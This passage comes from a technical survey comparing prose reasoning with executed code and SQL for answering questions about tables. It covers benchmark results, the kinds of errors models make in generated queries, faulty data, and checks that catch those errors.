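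Written reasoning still did better in some cases. On the hardest questions, such as the shortest period in which an athlete won gold, silver and bronze in the same event, Gemini scored 65.9% with written reasoning and 59.2% with SQL. GPT-4o scored 64.1% with written reasoning and 66.7% with SQL. Writing a correct query for such a question can be harder than working through a short list of medals.

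### Choosing between text and code

If neither method is always better, a model could choose between them for each question. *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) studied how well models make this choice on 14 tasks in mathematics, logic and planning, none of which involved tables.

In one study, GPT-4o with OpenAI's code interpreter chose between text and code based on how difficult a problem appeared. It correctly multiplied small numbers in text and very large numbers with code, but it made mistakes on medium-sized numbers because it was still multiplying them in text. GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 switched to code at smaller numbers and made no mistakes. A model could make a similar error with a table of 30 or 40 rows, which looks short enough to count by reading.

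Telling GPT-4o to use code raised its score on multiplication from 38% to 100%, but lowered its score on questions about dates from 88% to 64%. Models also sometimes wrote code that didn't compute the answer. When asked to combine four numbers to make 24, GPT-3.5 wrote a program that searched through the possible combinations, while GPT-4o mini guessed a formula and used Python only to check the result. A table program has the same flaw if the model picks out the qualifying rows itself and uses Python only to count them.

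Models did best overall when they answered once in text and once in code, then wrote a final answer based on both. On a scale where 100 means the best score on every task, this approach averaged 79.5 across the six models, compared with 77.2 for code alone and 73.9 for text alone. Having a model rate its confidence in each method and use the higher-rated one averaged only 69.4, although it worked well for GPT-4o. For o1-preview, which Chen and colleagues tested on five tasks, code alone did best, scoring 93.3 against 90.2 for the combination.

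TableMaster similarly chooses between prose and code for each table. The model reasons in prose about small tables and those without numbers, and writes a plan and then a program for the rest. With GPT-4o mini, the full system scored 78.1% on WikiTableQuestions, compared with 76.1% without programs and 73.9% without the prose option. With GPT-4o, the full system scored 84.6%, less than a point above ordinary written reasoning. A strong model thus gains little on short tables from being able to switch to code.

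### Newer models and the cost of tools

The most recent comparison, from November 2026, also has mixed results. Belkhiter and colleagues gave six open models their questions about network documents in three ways. The first was a single call to the model. In the second, called ReAct, the model alternated between writing Python and reading the output. The third added a plan beforehand and a check afterwards. They report these average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

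| Model | Single call | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.75 | 0.42 |

The gains were largest on aggregation and on comparisons across rows or columns, and smallest on finding a single cell. This agrees with the theory that an executor helps most when many cells have to be combined. But access to Python also lowered some scores considerably, and neither a model's size nor its family predicted which scores would fall. Of the two gpt-oss models, one gained slightly and the other lost 0.33. The tables average only about 14 rows, which also limits how much execution can help. The test includes no frontier models, and the frontier models in *FinSheet-Bench* had no code tool.

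The improvements required more tokens. ReAct used 1.5 to 16 times as many tokens as a single call, and the version with planning and checking used 4.6 to 40 times as many. *TabTracer* explains that agents use so many tokens because each tool call can put the table back into the model's input. If a table has 4,000 tokens, five calls would use 20,000 input tokens for the table alone. Cao and Liu measured a similar effect on 100 TabFact statements. The many-step Chain-of-Table used 13,210 input tokens per statement, while TableMaster used 3,394.

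Running a query takes little compute, and the query stays short however long the table is, whereas a list of rows in prose grows with the table. Most of the compute goes to the model processing the table repeatedly, planning, and checking its work. A single query can therefore use less compute than written reasoning on a long table, but an agent that runs several rounds of Python will usually use more on a table of 14 rows.

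Current models often combine the two methods by reasoning in writing before producing a program. *ReasonTabQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about industrial tables, reports that thinking models consistently outperformed non-thinking versions by 5 to 10%. Leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5 still reached only 67.58% overall.

### When each method leads

*Same Content, Different Representations* ends with a decision tree for choosing a method. For structured tables, the tree leads to SQL if the column names are clear and to a hybrid method if they are missing or ambiguous. For tables with facts in sentences, the choice depends on length. SQL becomes competitive on long tables once the facts have been assigned to stable columns. On short tables, a language model alone is enough for lookups, and a hybrid is better for questions with several steps.

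The other comparisons suggest a larger role for written reasoning than it has in this tree. On tables of 10 or 20 rows, a capable model can be more accurate when it reasons in prose than when it writes programs, even on counts and sums, especially if the cells contain footnote marks or mixed formats. Written reasoning also works better when the headers are in an unexpected place or have several levels, unless the system first repairs the layout.

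Executed programs do better than written reasoning when the table is long or wide, its columns are consistent, and the program reads the stored data directly. They are also safer when the table contradicts what the model learned in training, which may happen if the table has been updated or corrected. Most of these advantages disappear if the model has to copy the values into its code.

Neither method is reliable alone for a long, untidy table. Python cleaning followed by SQL, as in ProgramTab, suits cells with a regular pattern, such as a result followed by a score. When the meaning of each row must be judged separately, as with the unlabelled messages in Oolong, a program that calls a model for each row and counts the labels itself works better. For short tables, where extra attempts take little compute, a vote between written reasoning and programs can catch mistakes that either method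 would repeat on its own.

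## Where generated programs go wrong

Suppose someone recording the football results typed "W" instead of "win" for the Stoke match. The database runs the query for home wins correctly and gives no error message, but it returns 1 instead of 2 because only one home match now has "win" in its result column. The model could have caught the problem only by looking at the values in that column.

A wrong answer from a program that runs is harder to notice than a crash, like the one pandas produces on a transposed table, because no error message prompts the model to try again. In *Data Analysis in the Wild*, Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues (2026) examined the wrong answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave when it wrote Python to analyse government data. In 32.4% of them, the program left out a filter that the question implied but did not state. Some population tables, for example, have rows for men, women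 and the total, so adding up the whole column counts everyone twice. If the match table ended with a row for the total attendance of 116,900, summing the column would return 233,800.

Another 23.2% of the wrong answers came from failed conversions, such as misreading dates that put the day first or leaving "1,234,567" as text. The program used the wrong table in 4.3%.

### The wrong operation or column

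Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas (2026), in *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?*, had 11 models translate ten questions from BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark, 50 times each. One question was which year had the most races. The reference query counts the races in each year, but Claude Opus 4.5 looked for the highest round number. In simplified form, the two queries rank the years like this:

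```sql
ORDER BY COUNT(round) DESC  -- reference query
ORDER BY MAX(round) DESC    -- Claude Opus 4.5
```

If each season's rounds are numbered from 1 without gaps, the highest round equals the number of races, and both queries return the same year. The results can differ if a race is missing from the table. For example, a season with rounds 1 to 17 and 19 has 18 races in the table, but its highest round is 19.

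The error was partly due to BIRD's own wording, which includes the hint that the most races "refers to max(round)". Such queries failed the scoring mainly because they returned a second column, which Eizaguirre and colleagues consider harmless. Across all models and questions, 930 of the 5,500 queries returned something other than the expected result. Of the aggregation errors, 44% mixed up MAX and COUNT, but there were only ten questions, so this one could account for most of those mix-ups.

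*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) documents clearer cases, drawn from 900 transcripts of three open models working as agents with files and databases. When a task concerned orders worth more than a given amount, such as 24,734, the models sometimes compared that figure with the order's ID instead of its amount. Llama 4 Maverick made this mistake in 12 of its 28 failed attempts at one task.

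DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three models, failed 10 of 30 attempts at a task that included tables it didn't need. In each failure, it tried to compute revenue by multiplying the order amount by a product's base price, although the order amount was already the revenue.

### Guessed values

A condition in a query has to match the spelling in the table, and the models often guessed that spelling. In one of Roig's examples, Granite 4 Small filtered for the region "SW", which matched no rows. The database returned 0, and the model submitted it without checking. In some versions of these tasks 0 is the right answer, so a result of 0 does not prove the query was wrong.

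Looking at a few rows is not always enough to write a correct program. DeepSeek V3.1 failed 10 of 30 attempts at a task with four data files, and in each failed attempt it had read only a few lines of every file. It sometimes took "inactive" orders to mean all orders whose status was not "active", although the task required one particular status. It also took "East" to include "Northeast" and "Southeast", which were separate regions in the data.

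When a task named a company with no records, the correct answer was 0, but DeepSeek sometimes substituted a company with a similar name. In other attempts it dropped the company filter and included every company. Both changes produce a plausible number, which a user is less likely to question than a zero.

### Faulty data

Even a query with the right operation and correctly spelled conditions can fail on faulty data. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, measured the effect with 53 questions about clean tables. Experts wrote functions that damaged up to a tenth of the rows in one of five ways:

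- missing values
- obviously bad values, such as −1 or 9999
- outliers, such as a resting heart rate of 220
- inconsistent formats, such as "22 lbs" and "weight = 22"
- contradictions, such as a taxi ride that ends before it starts.

To get the right answer, a model had to correct a faulty value if other cells determined it, and otherwise leave out the row. The prompt contained the whole table and told the model to watch for all five kinds of fault. The models answered either in text or with a Python tool:

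| Table | o4-mini, text | o4-mini, Python | Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Python | GPT-4.1, text | GPT-4.1, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 83.0% | 100% | 71.7% | 84.9% | 17.0% | 98.1% |
| missing values | 49.1% | 50.9% | 50.9% | 73.6% | 13.2% | 37.7% |
| bad values | 58.5% | 54.7% | 56.6% | 54.7% | 11.3% | 41.5% |
| outliers | 56.2% | 83.3% | 47.9% | 64.6% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
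| inconsistent formats | 73.6% | 79.2% | 56.6% | 73.6% | 28.3% | 73.6% |
| contradictions | 32.1% | 41.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% | 12.5% | 30.4% |

With Python, o4-mini correctly answered every question about clean tables but only 41.1% of those about tables with contradictions. Python raised GPT-4.1's score by 81 points on clean tables but by only 18 on tables with contradictions. Each score covers about 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

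In a separate test, Gu and colleagues used ten of the questions and varied the size of the tables from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. When models answered in text, accuracy fell to nearly zero at the largest size, but it stayed roughly constant when they used Python. Among tables with the same number of tokens, models answering in text did better on wide tables with few rows than on narrow ones with many rows, because they usually worked through a table row by row.

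Models with Python often applied a standard routine, such as dropping every row with a missing value, without working out what was wrong with the data. Dropping rows helps only if those rows should be removed. If a patient's body mass index is missing but the height and weight are there, the missing value can be calculated, and dropping the row can distort the average. With Python, o4-mini got 67.6% of the answers right when the correct repair was to drop rows, but 44.8% when it had to work out a value from other cells.

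### Finding a fault and repairing it

A model can go wrong on a damaged table by overlooking the fault or by not knowing how to handle it. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues separated these two causes using 154 of RADAR's damaged tables. Human reviewers identified every faulty cell that could affect the answer and decided whether to correct it or drop the row. Each model then answered from the damaged table, from a copy with the faulty cells marked, and from a fully repaired copy.

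| Model | Method | Original | Faults marked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | text | 16.2% | 18.8% | 29.2% |
| Qwen Plus | Python | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | text | 35.7% | 31.8% | 67.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Python | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | text | 18.8% | 22.7% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Python | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |

With Python, marking the faults raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, though this gain could be due to chance. Supplying the repaired table instead of the marked one added another 39 to 59 points, so most of the difficulty was in deciding what to do about a known fault. The marks may also have caused some trouble, since they turned a number such as 220 into text that a program had to clean up.

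On the repaired tables, GPT-5 Mini answered 97.4% of the questions correctly when it ran Python but only 37.0% when it worked in text, even though the tables had only about 8,000 tokens.

### The wrong analysis

A program can be correct line by line and still apply a method that doesn't suit the question. In September 2026, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues tested this in *SLEUTHBENCH* with six frontier models and a Python tool. They took public tables of 1,000 rows, on subjects such as house prices and bicycle rentals, and planted a new pattern in each so that a model could not answer from memory of the original table.

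Some questions were about data quality, such as which label in a column stands for missing values. Others were about how columns affect a target, such as the house price. A model might have to find the column that has no effect on the target, the value at which a column's effect peaks, or the two columns with the strongest joint effect. The last column of the table gives the scores on these effect questions when the models could also look up precomputed statistics.

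| Model | Data quality | Effects | Effects, with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.5% | 51.6% | 82.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.5% | 45.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.9% | 34.4% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.2% | 29.7% | 65.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.6% | 18.8% | 53.1% |
| All six | 83.8% | 41.9% | 68.0% |

The high scores on data quality are consistent with the results from RADAR. The data quality questions point the model to a problem in the data, but in RADAR the model has to notice the problem while answering a question about something else.

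In one table of motorway traffic, the planted pattern linked traffic to the combination of month and temperature. GPT-5.6 Luna tried several measures of joint effects in Python and chose month and weather description instead. The 12 months and 28 weather descriptions form 336 possible combinations, so the table's 1,000 rows average about three per combination. Jia and colleagues suggest that such small groups made a chance pattern look strong.

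On effect questions, the models also scored lower when the question described a statistical idea, such as an interaction, in business language (32.8%) than when it named the idea (51.0%). With the precomputed statistics, these scores rose to 65.1% and 70.8%. The statistics included fitted effects for single columns and pairs of columns, the same form as the planted patterns, so they may help less with other kinds of analysis.

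### BIRD and Spider 2.0

Text-to-SQL benchmarks also contain errors. BIRD and Spider 2.0 supply a reference query for each question and score a system by comparing its result with that query's result. If the reference query returns the wrong result, a correct answer is marked wrong.

*Spider 2.0* consists of harder questions modelled on work with company databases. At the end of May 2026, the top three systems on XLANG Lab's leaderboard for one version, Spider 2.0-Snow, scored 90.31, 86.28 and 84.10. In February 2026, five of the ten models in Eizaguirre and colleagues' main comparison scored 100% on a few BIRD questions chosen because nearly all the models did well on them.

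*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) audits BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow and concludes that errors are widespread in both. For BIRD, the audit covered Mini-Dev, a selection of 498 distinct questions. Spider 2.0-Snow has 547 questions, but only 121 have public reference queries, so outsiders cannot check the rest. Leaderboard scores therefore measure agreement with the reference queries, and a system that scores 90 is not necessarily better than one that scores 84.

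The audit also found that the databases supplied with Mini-Dev contain fewer rows than the originals. With fewer rows, a wrong query is more likely to return the right result by accident, as spurious programs do, so the audit used the originals to judge queries.

### What checking can catch

Several studies measured how much a check or extra information improves a model's programs:

| Remedy | Model | Before | After |
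|---|---|---|---|
| instruction to look up table and column names first | Granite 4 Small | 13 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| the same, plus a rule for missing companies | DeepSeek V3.1 | 52.9% | 87.5% |
| summary of the values in each column | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| review of the program's output, added to the summary | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0% | 37.9% |
| retries after error messages, added to both | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.9% | 39.3% |
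| repeated search for faults, plus repair instructions | Qwen Plus | 54.0% | 64.9% |

The first two results come from Roig, the next three from Hasegawa and colleagues, and the last from Zhang and colleagues. The studies used different tasks, so the sizes of their gains are not comparable.

**Inspecting the data first** takes little extra work and can help a great deal. Granite had been guessing table and column names, and one added instruction to inspect the data stopped this. DeepSeek's instruction also told it to answer 0 when a company was missing, so not all of its gain came from inspection.

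Results also depend on what the prompt shows the model about the table. When Hasegawa and colleagues increased the sample in the prompt from 10 rows to as many as 200, Gemini's score fell from about 31% to 27.5%. A summary listing the distinct values of each category column worked better. For the match table, this summary would show "W" alongside "win", "draw" and "loss".

**Checking row counts** can expose the same fault. This query counts the home matches by result:

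```sql
SELECT result, COUNT(*) FROM matches WHERE venue = 'home' GROUP BY result;
```

It returns one match each for "win", "W", "draw" and "loss". If the model counted only the three expected labels, the total would be 3, one short of the 4 home matches. None of these studies measured the benefit of row counts separately.

Reviewing the answer alone is a weaker check, because it catches only implausible results. In one of Roig's tasks, Llama 4 Maverick often used the column name "age" instead of "AGE_YRS", and its code returned an average age of 0. The model usually identified this result as impossible and corrected the program. An incorrect count of one home win would be less likely to be caught, because it is plausible.

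**Comparing independent programs** helps when their mistakes differ, as the votes among GPT-3.5's answers showed, but programs can also agree on a wrong answer. In Eizaguirre and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each scored 100% on the questions in the main comparison but had 50 queries rejected. This suggests that each model failed the question about races in all 50 attempts, in which case a vote would not have helped.

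Programs from different models often disagree on difficult data. While building their benchmark, Hasegawa and colleagues had four models from 2024 write programs for the same questions about government tables. All four programs gave the same answer to only 6% of the questions. A rule that flagged every disagreement would have sent nearly all the questions to a person for review.

Zhang and colleagues' procedure finds and repairs faults in the data itself. A model inspects five copies of the table, each with the rows in a different order. It then checks each suspected fault and follows instructions on whether to correct the value, drop the row or leave it alone. The procedure raised the accuracy of five models with Python by 3.8 to 18.5 points across all 313 tables in the test, although the smallest gain, for GPT-5 Mini, could be due to chance.

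The best of the five, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reached 67.7%, far below the 93 to 98% that other models achieved on the 154 tables repaired by people. The search also raises false alarms. Across five inspections, Qwen Plus flagged at least one row in 10 of 13 tables that had no fault that could affect the answer. If the model then tries to repair those rows, it may introduce an error into a correct table.
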